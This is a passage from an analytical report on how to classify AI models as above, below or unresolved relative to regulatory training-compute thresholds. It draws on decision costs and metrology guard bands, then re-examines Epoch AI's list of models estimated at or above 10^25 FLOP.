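|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the threshold | 85% | 69% | 63% |
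| 3 times | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| 5 times | 99% | 87% | 78% |
| 10 times | over 99.9% | 95% | 87% |

The interval rule with a 90% interval is therefore the same as a probability rule with cut-offs of 95% and 5%, but only if the interval leaves equal probability beyond each end. Some statisticians prefer the highest-density interval, which is usually the shortest interval that contains the required probability, but its position depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the 90% highest-density interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the one already given. On a linear scale, it runs from about 5.8×10^24 to 8.2×10^25 FLOP. The model would then be unresolved at the EU threshold and confidently below the American one, even though the evidence is the same.

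Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, showed that conclusions under a rule introduced by the psychologist John Kruschke can depend on the scale used. The rule tests whether a quantity equals a reference value, such as zero. The researcher chooses a "region of practical equivalence", a range of values too close to the reference value for the difference to matter, then rejects the reference value if the highest-density interval lies wholly outside the region, accepts it if the interval lies wholly inside, and otherwise withholds judgement. In one example, a hamster identifies 32 of 47 pieces of cheese correctly. A researcher using the rule would conclude that the hamster is not guessing when working with probabilities, but would reach no conclusion when working with odds. Etz and colleagues recommend intervals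 with fixed probabilities beyond each end, which give the same result on every scale.

A region of practical equivalence could also be useful for a model very close to a threshold. For example, Inflection-2's developer reported 1.0×10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so a database could describe it as at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. This would not help with a law that treats models above and below the threshold differently.

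The lognormal formula is least reliable for models far from the threshold, because it assigns too little probability to gross mistakes, such as using a model's total parameters instead of its active ones. For a model with a best estimate of 10^24 FLOP and an error factor of 3, the formula gives a 0.03% chance that the true figure is above 10^25. If there is a 5% chance that the error factor should be 30 instead, that probability rises to about 0.7%. For a model with a best estimate of 2×10^25, the same change lowers the probability only from 85% to 84%.

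The formula also assumes that the interval reflects everything the estimator knows. An interval based only on test scores leaves out what the estimator usually knows about the developer. Suppose the scores suggest 2×10^25 FLOP with an error factor of 5, which gives a 76% chance of being above the EU threshold. If similar developers' models typically take about 3×10^24 FLOP, with an error factor of 10, combining the two estimates reduces the chance to little better than even. OIML treats combining prior knowledge with a measurement as the normal way to reason, although the prior knowledge makes little difference when the measurement is precise.

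### Choosing cut-offs by the cost of mistakes

Cut-offs of 95% and 5% treat a false "above" and a false "below" as equally bad, but often one is worse than the other. A regulator deciding which developers to question may consider it worse to overlook a model that is above the threshold than to send an unnecessary letter. For a newspaper about to report that a company has broken the law, a false "above" is worse.

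Suppose that a false "above" costs A, a false "below" costs B, and leaving a model unresolved costs D. The last of these might be the price of further investigation, or the inconvenience to someone who needed an answer. Correct labels cost nothing. If the probability that the model is above the threshold is p, the expected costs are:

- **Label it above:** A × (1 − p)
- **Label it below:** B × p
- **Leave it unresolved:** D

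Labeling the model "above" has a lower expected loss than leaving it unresolved when A × (1 − p) < D, or equivalently p > 1 − D/A. Labeling it "below" has a lower expected loss than leaving it unresolved when B × p < D, or p < D/B. Between these cut-offs, leaving the model unresolved has the lowest expected loss.

There is room for an unresolved class only if the lower cut-off is below the upper one:

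D/A + D/B < 1, or equivalently D < AB / (A + B)

If the penalty for leaving a model unresolved is greater than this, guessing is always better. The best rule then labels a model "above" whenever p exceeds A / (A + B) and "below" otherwise.

With A = 1, B = 5 and D = 0.2, the upper cut-off is 1 − 0.2/1 = 0.80 and the lower cut-off is 0.2/5 = 0.04. There is an unresolved class because D is below the limit of 5/6. If D were above that limit, a regulator with the same A and B should classify a model as above the threshold if it has more than a one-in-six chance of being above it.

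These values of A, B and D would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the EU threshold but leave it unresolved at the American one, since its 5% probability of exceeding that threshold is just over the lower cut-off. A newspaper might use A = 20, B = 1 and D = 0.5, which give cut-offs of 0.975 and 0.50. It would then leave the model unresolved at the EU threshold, while the regulator would label it above, even if the two agreed completely about the evidence.

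At 10^25 FLOP, the regulator's costs produce the following unresolved ranges, compared with those from the 90% interval rule:

| Error factor | Interval rule | A = 1, B = 5, D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3×10^24 to 3×10^25 | 3.1×10^24 to 1.8×10^25 |
| 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 | 8.6×10^23 to 3.2×10^25 |
| 30 | 3.3×10^23 to 3×10^26 | 2.7×10^23 to 5.7×10^25 |

Most of the difference is at the upper end, where the regulator is much more willing to label a model "above". Up to one in five models just over the upper cut-off would be below the threshold, so calling them "confidently above" would be misleading. Cut-offs of 95% and 5% are more suitable for a public list, whose users weigh mistakes differently. These cut-offs correspond to treating a wrong label in either direction as 20 times as bad as leaving a model unresolved.

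This way of choosing cut-offs comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declined to identify a character. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes when both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c: choose the first class if its probability is above 1 − c, choose the second if the first class's probability is below c, and otherwise reject. The condition for an unresolved class also has a precedent. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's method to unequal penalties and allows rejection only if two thresholds add up to no more than 1. The computer scientist Yiyu Yao developed a similar theory of "three-way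 decisions", where the choices are to accept, reject or not commit.

Chow's rule minimizes the expected loss only if the probabilities are right. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), they can't be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities can make the rule perform worse than one with separately chosen thresholds for each class. With enough past cases, an estimator could set the cut-offs to whatever had worked best, but there are too few cases for AI models to do this well. For most models, though, the rule doesn't need precise probabilities. With an upper cut-off of 0.80, for instance, a model gets the same classification whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

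Some models are unresolved because there is almost no basis for assigning a probability. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for declining to classify, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. In an ambiguous case, the evidence fits more than one class, while a novel case is unlike those used to develop the method. The 22 models that Epoch AI could not rule out include both. For some, Epoch's interval contained the threshold. For others, Epoch had too little information to make an estimate and relied on the model's leaderboard ranking and the developer's resources. One more published number may be enough to improve the estimate for a model of the first kind, but the second kind may need a new method.

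### Guard bands

Engineers apply the same idea more simply by moving the limit by a fixed margin, called a guard band, and comparing the measured value with the new limit, so they don't have to calculate a probability for every item. The margin's width depends on the measurement uncertainty and on how sure they want to be. Without a guard band, an item measured exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on either side.

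In OIML's speeding-ticket example, a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h. They should issue a ticket only if the radar shows at least 107 km/h, which is a guard band of 7% of the limit. An equally strict test at the EU threshold would require a best estimate of about 7.9×10^25 FLOP, even with an error factor of only 3. That guard band is nearly seven times the threshold itself.

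Laboratories use guard bands of several standard widths. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, lists them as multiples of U, the half-width of a 95% interval, and gives the maximum risk of wrongly accepting an item for each width. The last column below applies these widths to classifying a model with an error factor of 3 as above 10^25 FLOP.

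| Guard band | Greatest risk of a mistake | Lowest best estimate that counts as above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10^25 FLOP |
| 0.83 U | 5% | 3.0×10^25 |
| U | 2.5% | 3.8×10^25 |
| 1.5 U | 0.16% | 7.4×10^25 |
| 3 U | one in a million | 5.5×10^26 |

The guard band of 0.83 U gives the same result as a 90% interval. It comes from ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), a standard for checking machine parts and measuring equipment, which sets a default probability of 95% for showing either that a part meets its specification or that it does not. Results that show neither fall in an "uncertainty zone". This zone counts against whoever has to prove the point, so a supplier trying to show that a part conforms must treat it as a failure, and a customer trying to show that the part does not conform must treat it as a pass. Who would have to prove the point under the AI laws is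 a legal question.

Some laboratories divide the middle zone in two. ILAC describes a scheme with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. A conditional result means that the measured value is on one side of the limit but the true value could be on the other. A scheme for AI models could similarly divide the unresolved class into "probably above" and "probably below". Epoch AI's survey separates out 22 models that are probably below 10^25 FLOP, but its 33 models estimated to be at or above the threshold include both near-certain and doubtful cases.

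ILAC also expects laboratories and their customers to agree on a rule before taking measurements, because the same measurement can pass under one guard band and fail under another. Anyone sorting AI models should likewise fix the confidence level, or the weight given to each kind of error, before seeing which models fall near the cut-offs.

The comparison with engineering is limited because OIML's method assumes that the quantity is defined precisely enough to have essentially one true value, and that the person measuring it has corrected any known tendency to read too high or too low. Estimates of training compute often fail both conditions. A model's total can depend on whether synthetic data counts, and estimates from test scores are probably too high for newer, more efficient models. Because a wider guard band is a poor remedy for either problem, the estimator should choose a definition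 first, then correct the best estimate for any known bias before calculating a probability.

### Objections to an unresolved class

Sorting models into classes may seem unnecessary if an estimator can calculate a probability, because classes lose information. With an error factor of 10, a model with a best estimate of 9×10^25 FLOP has a 94% chance of being above the EU threshold, and one with a best estimate of 1.1×10^24 FLOP has a 6% chance, yet both are classed as unresolved. A small increase in the first estimate would change that model's label to "above", even though the evidence had hardly changed.

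This is a good reason to publish the probability, but people who use the estimates still have to make yes-or-no decisions. A regulator has to decide whether to write to a developer, and a database with a filter for models above 10^25 FLOP has to show or hide each model. Without published classes, each user would choose a cut-off, perhaps without saying so, and many would use the best estimate, which amounts to a cut-off of 50%.

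A probability can also look more precise than it is. The chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP ranged from 3% to 11%, depending on what Epoch meant by its range. A class is less sensitive to such differences unless the probability is close to a cut-off. The best practice is therefore to publish the probability, the best estimate, and the interval with its confidence level, and to use the class as a summary.

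A more serious objection is that an estimator can avoid ever being wrong by using an interval so wide that every model is unresolved. This problem is familiar in research on classification. According to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow's later paper, a recognition system's performance depends on the tradeoff between its errors and its rejections, which are the cases it declines to classify. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this tradeoff, a graph of the error rate against the share of cases rejected. An estimator who reports the number of false labels therefore also needs to report the share of models left unresolved.

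As a small illustration, the table below sorts the seven estimates from Epoch's test of benchmark imputation, described in the previous section, against a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It shows the results for different error factors and totals the penalties for each, with A = 1, B = 5 and D = 0.2.

| Error factor | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no interval) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
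| 1.6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2.2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 |

Intervals based on factors of 2.2 and 5 both avoid the two mistakes, but the 2.2 interval labels four models correctly instead of one and has half the penalty. Once the mistakes are gone, widening the interval only leaves more models unresolved, and the penalty rises again.

This does not show that 2.2 is the right factor for future models, since the sample is tiny and the comparison uses answers that an estimator would not have had. But the same calculation would work on a longer record. If an estimator publishes labels and intervals before developers disclose their figures, anyone can later count the mistakes and unresolved models and check the intervals' calibration. If the 90% intervals contained the true value every time over dozens of disclosures, they would probably be too wide.

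## What happens when the rule is applied to a real list of models?

Epoch AI's survey lists 33 models that it estimated took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, but the interval rule would leave most of them unresolved. Epoch listed a model if its best estimate reached the threshold, or if it had no estimate but thought the model had probably crossed it. With the error factors in Epoch's documentation, only three models are confidently above the threshold. That count is too low, because some developers have published enough to settle the question, but taking this information into account adds only a few more.

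### How Epoch AI built the list

Epoch AI looked for candidates among recent releases from leading developers, models with high scores on standard tests, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It went through the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough chips to train at this scale: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers in its database more briefly. Anthropic was not among the seven, although five of its models are on the list.

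To find models from lesser-known developers, Epoch filtered by test scores. It searched general tests such as MMLU and GPQA, and the Chatbot Arena and HELM leaderboards, for models that did at least as well as the weakest of the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, all of which it considered over the threshold. For Chinese models it used the CompassRank and CompassArena leaderboards and set a lower bar, looking at any model that scored above those known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B.

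The compute of the three reference models is uncertain, but this matters little for a filter that only picks out models for closer study. A bigger weakness is that the filter can miss models that used a lot of compute but scored badly or never appeared on a leaderboard. For example, Saudi Aramco had not released its Metabrain model, which is on the list because the company described it to the press. The survey also covers only models that developers have disclosed.

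Epoch added the candidates to its database and estimated their compute by the methods described earlier. It did not count fine-tuned versions of a listed model separately, so the variants of Llama 3.1 405B are a single entry. This produced the list of 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch believed were under the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Epoch also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models on this scale and found none.

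The survey describes the situation in mid-2025. It includes Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released that May, but not Grok 4, which xAI released in July.

### A strict re-sort

Epoch divided the two groups by which side of the threshold it thought each model was more likely to be on, so they don't correspond to "above" and "unresolved". Epoch counted a model with a best estimate of 1.1×10^25 FLOP among the 33 even if that estimate could easily have been wrong by a factor of three.

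If the survey's precision terms correspond to the error factors for Epoch's database labels, the 33 models sort as follows:

| Epoch's term | Error factor | Models | Best estimate needed to be confidently above | Models that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 3 | 9 | over 3×10^25 FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Grok-3 |
| Low-precision | 10 | 14 | over 10^26 | None (the highest is GPT-4.5, at 6.4×10^25) |
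| Speculative, with a figure | 31 | 2 | over 3.1×10^26 | None (the higher is Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26) |
| Speculative, without a figure | – | 8 | – | None |

The survey's best estimate for Grok-2 is 3.0×10^25 FLOP, so an error factor of 3 puts the lower end of its interval exactly on the 10^25 threshold. Under ISO's convention for intervals that only touch a limit, Grok-2 would count as above the threshold. But the unrounded estimate in Epoch's database is 2.96×10^25, which puts the lower end at 9.9×10^24 and makes the model unresolved. Grok-2's label means very little, because it depends on the third digit of an estimate that could be off by a factor of 3.

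Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the three models that qualify, at the time of the survey, and Epoch called its figure of 5.2×10^25 FLOP preliminary. The run would have crossed the threshold about a fifth of the way through, so whether the model qualified by then depends on how much of the training Meta had completed.

### Why each model needs its own interval

The strict re-sort overstates the uncertainty for models whose developers have published parameter and training token counts. A factor of 3 is the largest error the "Confident" label allows, not a typical one. The label also covers records where the developer reported everything and, in Epoch AI's words, "there is little room for error".

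Epoch's terms can also hide large differences in the evidence. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from its database as it stood in early 2025, includes notes on where the inputs for each estimate came from. For these five models, Epoch used the same formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8×10^25 | Meta published both |
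| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8×10^25 | Nvidia published both |
| Doubao-pro | 500 billion | 8.35 trillion | 2.5×10^25 | A post on a Chinese investors' website |
| GLM-4 (0116) | 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2×10^25 | Zhipu AI published the tokens; the parameters are a guess |
| Aramco Metabrain | 250 billion | 7 trillion | 1.05×10^25 | A trade-press article |

The survey calls the first four of these estimates high-precision, but the label fits only those for Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B. Nemotron-4 would be under the threshold only if Nvidia had overstated the model's size or its training data by a factor of 1.8. Counting the operations that the formula leaves out would only raise the total. Nvidia also reported using up to 6,144 H100 chips at a utilisation of 41–42%. At that rate, 1.8×10^25 FLOP would take about 12 weeks, a plausible length for a training run.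 Nemotron-4 is therefore confidently above the threshold, although its best estimate is lower than Grok-2's.

GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a much weaker case. With 10 trillion training tokens, it crosses the threshold if it has more than 167 billion parameters. Its predecessor had 130 billion, and Zhipu's paper implies that GLM-4 is larger, but the figure of 200 billion is an outside guess with no stated source, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. Epoch's database labeled the record "Likely", which fits the evidence better than the survey's label of "high-precision".

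Even the token count for ByteDance's Doubao-pro depends on a series of guesses. According to the post, ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used only about 10% of it. Epoch converted those 50 terabytes into 8.35 trillion tokens. It also assumed that every parameter is active for every token. The estimate's database label was "Speculative", and an error factor of 31 gives an interval from about 8×10^23 to 8×10^26 FLOP.

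The Metabrain estimate has a different problem. The article reported seven trillion "data points", and Epoch treated each one as a token. The estimate is only 5% above the threshold, so almost any other reading of "data points" could put the model below it.

Huawei's Pangu Ultra is also close to the threshold, but its estimate is better supported. The estimate of 1.1×10^25 FLOP is based on its parameter count and dataset size, and Huawei also compared the model's compute use with that of other models. If both inputs are accurate to within a few percent, Pangu Ultra is above the threshold, because the formula tends to undercount operations. A 10% error would leave its classification unresolved.

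Some models already have their own compute intervals. *Compute-intensive models* gives GPT-4 a 90% interval of 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 FLOP, an error factor of about 2.3. The same record had the label "Speculative", which implies a factor of 31. Even the narrower interval contains the threshold, so GPT-4 is unresolved. However, the lognormal formula from the previous section gives it about a 90% chance of being above the threshold.

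The estimate for Grok-2 comes from two remarks by xAI: that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4, and that Grok-3 took about 15 times as much as Grok-2. If the first remark is right, Grok-2 is at least as likely as GPT-4 to be above the threshold. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, so xAI may have been comparing Grok-2 with someone's estimate. If the second remark is right, Grok-2 is under the threshold only if Grok-3 took less than 1.5×10^26 FLOP, about a third of the survey's figure. Grok-2 is very probably above the threshold, but the evidence is not strong enough to call it "confidently" above.

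Based on the best available interval for each model, at least five of the 33 are confidently above the threshold: Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and, if Epoch's range for it is a 90% interval, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama 4 Behemoth is too if Meta got far enough with its training.

Models just under the threshold also have to be checked individually. Alibaba published the parameter count and number of training tokens for Qwen2.5-72B, which give 7.8×10^24 FLOP. An uncertainty of a factor of 3 would leave the model unresolved, but the published figures put it below the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B is harder to classify because Meta published two sets of figures that lead to different estimates. The parameter and token counts give 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Meta also reported 7 million H100-hours, from which Epoch estimated 9.98×10^24 FLOP by assuming 40% utilisation. Assuming 41% would have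 put the estimate over the threshold.

Epoch recorded a figure between the two estimates, 7.9×10^24. The estimate from parameters and tokens is better evidence because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. The chip-hours would give the same result if the chips had run at about 25% of their peak speed, or if Meta had included hours spent on other work. Llama 3.1 70B is therefore probably below the threshold, but someone who had only the chip-hours would have to leave it unresolved.

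### A reported figure at the threshold

A developer's own compute figure may not be enough to classify its model. When the startup Inflection AI announced Inflection-2 in November 2023, it said it had used 5,000 H100 chips for "~10²⁵ FLOPs". Epoch AI listed models with at least 10^25 FLOP, whereas the AI Act presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP. A model at exactly 10^25 would be on Epoch's list but outside the presumption.

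No real training run ends on such a round number, and the "~" shows that Inflection was rounding. If the company rounded to two digits, the true figure is between 9.95×10^24 and 1.05×10^25. If it rounded only to the nearest power of ten, the range is about 3.2×10^24 to 3.2×10^25. Both ranges contain the threshold, so the model's classification is unresolved under either wording of the rule, even though Epoch called the estimate high-precision.

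The difference in wording can still affect a database search. *Compute-intensive models* lists Inflection-2's training compute as 1.001×10^25, with a note that the final 1 is a software quirk, not a significant digit. A filter for models "greater than 10^25" would therefore include Inflection-2 by accident.

Its successor, Inflection-2.5, is on the list because Epoch assumed that it took at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperforms. Inflection said that the model took 40% as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch raised this to 1.0×10^25 based on its assumption, but developers often get better results from less compute. Without the assumption, the best estimate is below the threshold, with an interval of 3.3×10^24 to 1.8×10^25 (40% of GPT-4's).

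### Later figures from Epoch's database

Epoch AI has revised many of these estimates since mid-2025. The table compares the survey's figures with those Epoch published alongside a chart of test results for models released up to June 2026. The last column applies the error factor for each database label.

| Model | Survey (FLOP) | Later figure and label | Implied interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 4.6×10^26 | 3.5×10^26, Likely | 3.5×10^25 to 3.5×10^27 |
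| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | 3.8×10^26, Likely | 3.8×10^25 to 3.8×10^27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6×10^25 | 2.7×10^25, Speculative | 8.7×10^23 to 8.4×10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | None | – |
| GPT-4o | 3.8×10^25 | None | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6×10^25 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | Not yet released | 5.0×10^26, Speculative | 1.6×10^25 to 1.6×10^28 |
| GPT-5 | Not yet released | 6.6×10^25, Speculative | 2.1×10^24 to 2.0×10^27 |
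| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not yet released | 9.7×10^24, Likely | 9.7×10^23 to 9.7×10^25 |

GPT-4.5 is now above 10^25 FLOP even with the nominal factor of 10. Its best estimate has risen sixfold and is closer to the 2.6×10^26 calculated earlier from chips and days than to the survey's figure. Grok-3 is still confidently above 10^25, but its weaker label leaves it unresolved at the American threshold of 10^26. Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run, is confidently above 10^25 despite being labeled "Speculative", because its best estimate is 50 times the threshold.

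The best estimate of training compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, is 3% below the threshold. A list like Epoch's would classify it as below the threshold and Inflection-2 as above it, although the available evidence hardly distinguishes the two.

Many of the newest models have no compute figure, so anyone classifying the leading models now has to do it largely without numbers. The same data have no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. Claude Fable 5 still has the label "Confident", which therefore cannot refer to a compute estimate.

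### Models without a compute figure

Eight of the 33 models in the survey had no figure for training compute: OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and the video generator Sora, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch AI included them because of the models they were probably built on, how well they performed, and how many chips their developers had. For some other models, it also used remarks about cost. An argument has to establish a lower bound on training compute to justify the label "confidently above", and an upper bound to justify "confidently below".

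A model's **lineage** can provide a lower bound on its training compute. If a developer makes a new model by continuing to train an old one, the new total includes the old one's compute. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3×10^24 FLOP and R1 took 3.5×10^24, so V3's figure alone would have given a lower bound for R1 and, in this case, a good estimate.

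The argument is weaker for o1, because neither its parent model nor the parent's compute is public. Epoch thought that OpenAI had probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose compute Epoch had estimated from test scores at 3.8×10^25 FLOP. With an error factor of 5, GPT-4o has about a 91% chance of being above the threshold. If there is a 90% chance that o1's parent was GPT-4o or a model trained with at least as much compute, the argument gives o1 about an 82% chance of being above the threshold, plus a little for the possibility that a parent trained with less compute was also above it. It is also doubtful that a parent as capable as GPT-4o used as much compute, since a newer model could have matched GPT-4o with less.

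The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro works the same way but starts from a weaker estimate. Epoch thought Google had probably built it on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose compute was estimated from test scores at 1.6×10^25. With an error factor of 5, Gemini 1.5 Pro has only about a 68% chance of being above the threshold. Epoch has since removed its figures for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so both arguments now lack a starting estimate.

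An estimator can also use related models without knowing whether one was built from another. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4, 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 FLOP, is entirely above the threshold. It depends on the assumptions that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about 1–4×10^25 FLOP, and that Opus 4, as a larger and later model, took more. The second assumption is reasonable, but a larger model may not take more compute if its developer uses less data. For xAI's Grok-1.5, *Compute-intensive models* uses Grok-1 as a lower bound and Grok-2 as an upper one, and records the middle of the range, 9.3×10^24, which is below 10^25 even though the range extends above it.

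Similarly, a model's small size suggests that it is below the threshold. Epoch thought o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below it for this reason, but a developer can train a small model on a very large amount of data. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4o mini was 3.2×10^24 to 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which implies roughly a three-in-ten chance that it is above the threshold.

**Remarks about cost** can give a floor, a ceiling or both, depending on the wording. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. This gives both a floor and a ceiling for the compute, but they depend on what Anthropic paid for its chips. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold costs about $14 million, so a $20 million run would be above it. At $4 an hour, reaching the threshold costs about $28 million, and the same run would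 be below it. Amodei added that training had not involved a larger or more expensive model, which makes it less likely that his figure leaves out much compute used to generate synthetic data.

The estimate for Mistral Large is based on a remark that gives only an upper limit, that the French company Mistral reportedly spent less than €20 million on the model. Epoch took this to mean about €20 million, assumed a price of €1.90 per H100-hour and a utilisation of 30%, and got 1.1×10^25 FLOP. On those assumptions, the threshold corresponds to about €17.8 million. If Mistral spent €17 million, the remark would still be true, but the model would be below the threshold. Epoch's best estimate is close to the maximum that the remark allows, unless Mistral paid less per hour or used its chips more efficiently. Mistral Large should be classified as unresolved, and it could reasonably have been among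 the 22.

**The developer's hardware** can provide an upper bound on training compute but not a lower bound, because a company can use far less compute than its chips could deliver in the time available. Reka AI, a smaller developer, said that at its peak it had about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s. Epoch assumed two months of training at 50% utilisation and got 8.4×10^24 FLOP for its model Reka Core. At the same rate, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP after 71 days, so the upper bound depends on a guess about how long training lasted.

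For OpenAI and Google, the ceiling is too far above 10^25 FLOP to show whether a model crossed that threshold. Epoch instead used the companies' large resources as evidence that their models had crossed it. But access to enough chips is only grounds for suspecting that a particular model is above the threshold, because companies divide their chips among many projects. For example, Nvidia used 10,000 H100s for three months on Cosmos, a family of video models, which at 40% utilisation comes to about 3.1×10^25 FLOP. Epoch guessed that one of the larger Cosmos models accounted for a fifth of this, or 6.2×10^24 FLOP. That model was therefore probably under the threshold, although the family as a whole was well over it.

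**Comparing performance** also justifies only a suspicion that a model is over the threshold. Epoch thought GPT-4.1 was over it partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5. On Epoch's later index, which combines many tests into one score, the two are practically equal, at 137.5 and 137.6. Even a clear lead would not have established a floor on GPT-4.1's compute. On the same index, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.0 and Grok-2 scores 130.8, although Epoch estimates that Grok-2 took nine times as much compute and the versions tested came out two weeks apart. The uncertainty ranges of these two scores overlap, so DeepSeek-V3 may not be better, but it is at least comparable.

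These examples also show why poor performance is not a ceiling. A developer may simply have used its compute inefficiently.

Therefore, none of the eight models can be confidently classified as above the threshold. The reasoning models o1 and o3 have the strongest case, because a lineage argument would give them a lower bound on training compute if OpenAI confirmed which models it started from and how much compute those took. The cases for GPT-4.1 and the video generators depend only on performance and resources.

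### Video and image models

Epoch AI compared other video generators with Meta's Movie Gen, for which Meta had reported training compute slightly under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Sora and Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in user preference tests and on leaderboards, and their developers had ample chips. A model trained with only a little more compute than Movie Gen would cross the threshold, so it is plausible that Sora and Veo 2 did. However, a more efficient method could have produced the same improvement with less compute.

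For the same reason, Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its test scores. That reason applies equally to Veo 3, which Google released well after Meta described Movie Gen.

Kuaishou's Kling and ByteDance's Seedance perform very well, which suggests a lot of compute, but Epoch thought that their developers' access to chips made a total over 10^25 unlikely. Performance does not establish a minimum for compute, and Epoch had no firm limit on how many chips the companies had used, so it placed both models among the 22 that it could not rule out as exceeding the threshold. The interval rule would put Sora and Veo in the same class as Kling and Seedance. Epoch separated the two pairs by judging which side of the threshold each was more likely to be on, based mainly on the companies' resources.

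Image generators are further from the threshold than video generators. The reference model, Stable Diffusion 3, reportedly used less than 10^23 FLOP, so a better image model would have to use more than 100 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP. A video model would need only slightly more than Movie Gen used. Epoch noted that Recraft V3 was near the top of the image leaderboards in mid-2025, even though its developer probably could not have afforded 10^25 FLOP. Epoch therefore listed no image models.

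Recraft's success shows that a developer does not need 10^25 FLOP to make a leading image generator, but other companies may still have used that much. Limited hardware puts a reasonable ceiling on a small developer's training compute, whereas excluding models from a company such as Google relies on a judgement about what was likely.

### The earlier list at 10^23 FLOP

Epoch's earlier list, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), used a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and identified 81 models above it. A separate table listed 86 "unconfirmed" models that might have exceeded the threshold but whose developers had not published enough information to estimate their training compute.

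The search was broader than the one at 10^25. Besides checking leaderboards and model repositories, the researchers searched for AI news in 15 languages other than English and looked at the top 100 results for several terms in each. Chinese searches for phrases such as "trillion parameter" were among the most productive and turned up many models they had not known about.

To compile the unconfirmed table, Rahman and colleagues began with models from 2022 or later that had no compute figure. They removed fine-tuned models and any with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion pieces of training data. These limits were generous, since a language model exactly at both would take only about 1.8×10^20 FLOP to train, far below the threshold. They then checked the remaining models by hand and removed those whose hardware or abilities suggested that they were under 10^23 FLOP.

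The researchers classed a model as "unconfirmed" if it had no compute estimate, which is different from being "unresolved", where the interval contains the threshold. Claude 3 was unconfirmed because Anthropic had published so little about it. Epoch later estimated the largest version, Claude 3 Opus, at 1.6×10^25 FLOP, which is 160 times the threshold of 10^23. Even an error factor of 31 would leave it confidently above the threshold. Conversely, a model with a rough estimate of 2×10^23 would be in the main list, although its interval could extend well below the threshold.

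The two lists therefore depart from a strict sort in opposite ways. Epoch had no compute figures for some models that were almost certainly above 10^23, so it set them aside. At 10^25, it placed models without figures alongside Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute is known to within a few percent.

The separation between known and unconfirmed models above 10^23 FLOP became less clear as the list grew. By October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) had 127 models known to exceed the threshold and 94 unconfirmed ones that "likely" did. That makes 221 in total, but elsewhere on the same page Epoch described 221 models as having "known compute". In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) referred to at least 324 models "likely" to be above 10^23. The database now has a single field, "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP", for models that were or may have been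 over the threshold. It is checked for 521 models, and the field alone does not show which of them have a compute estimate.

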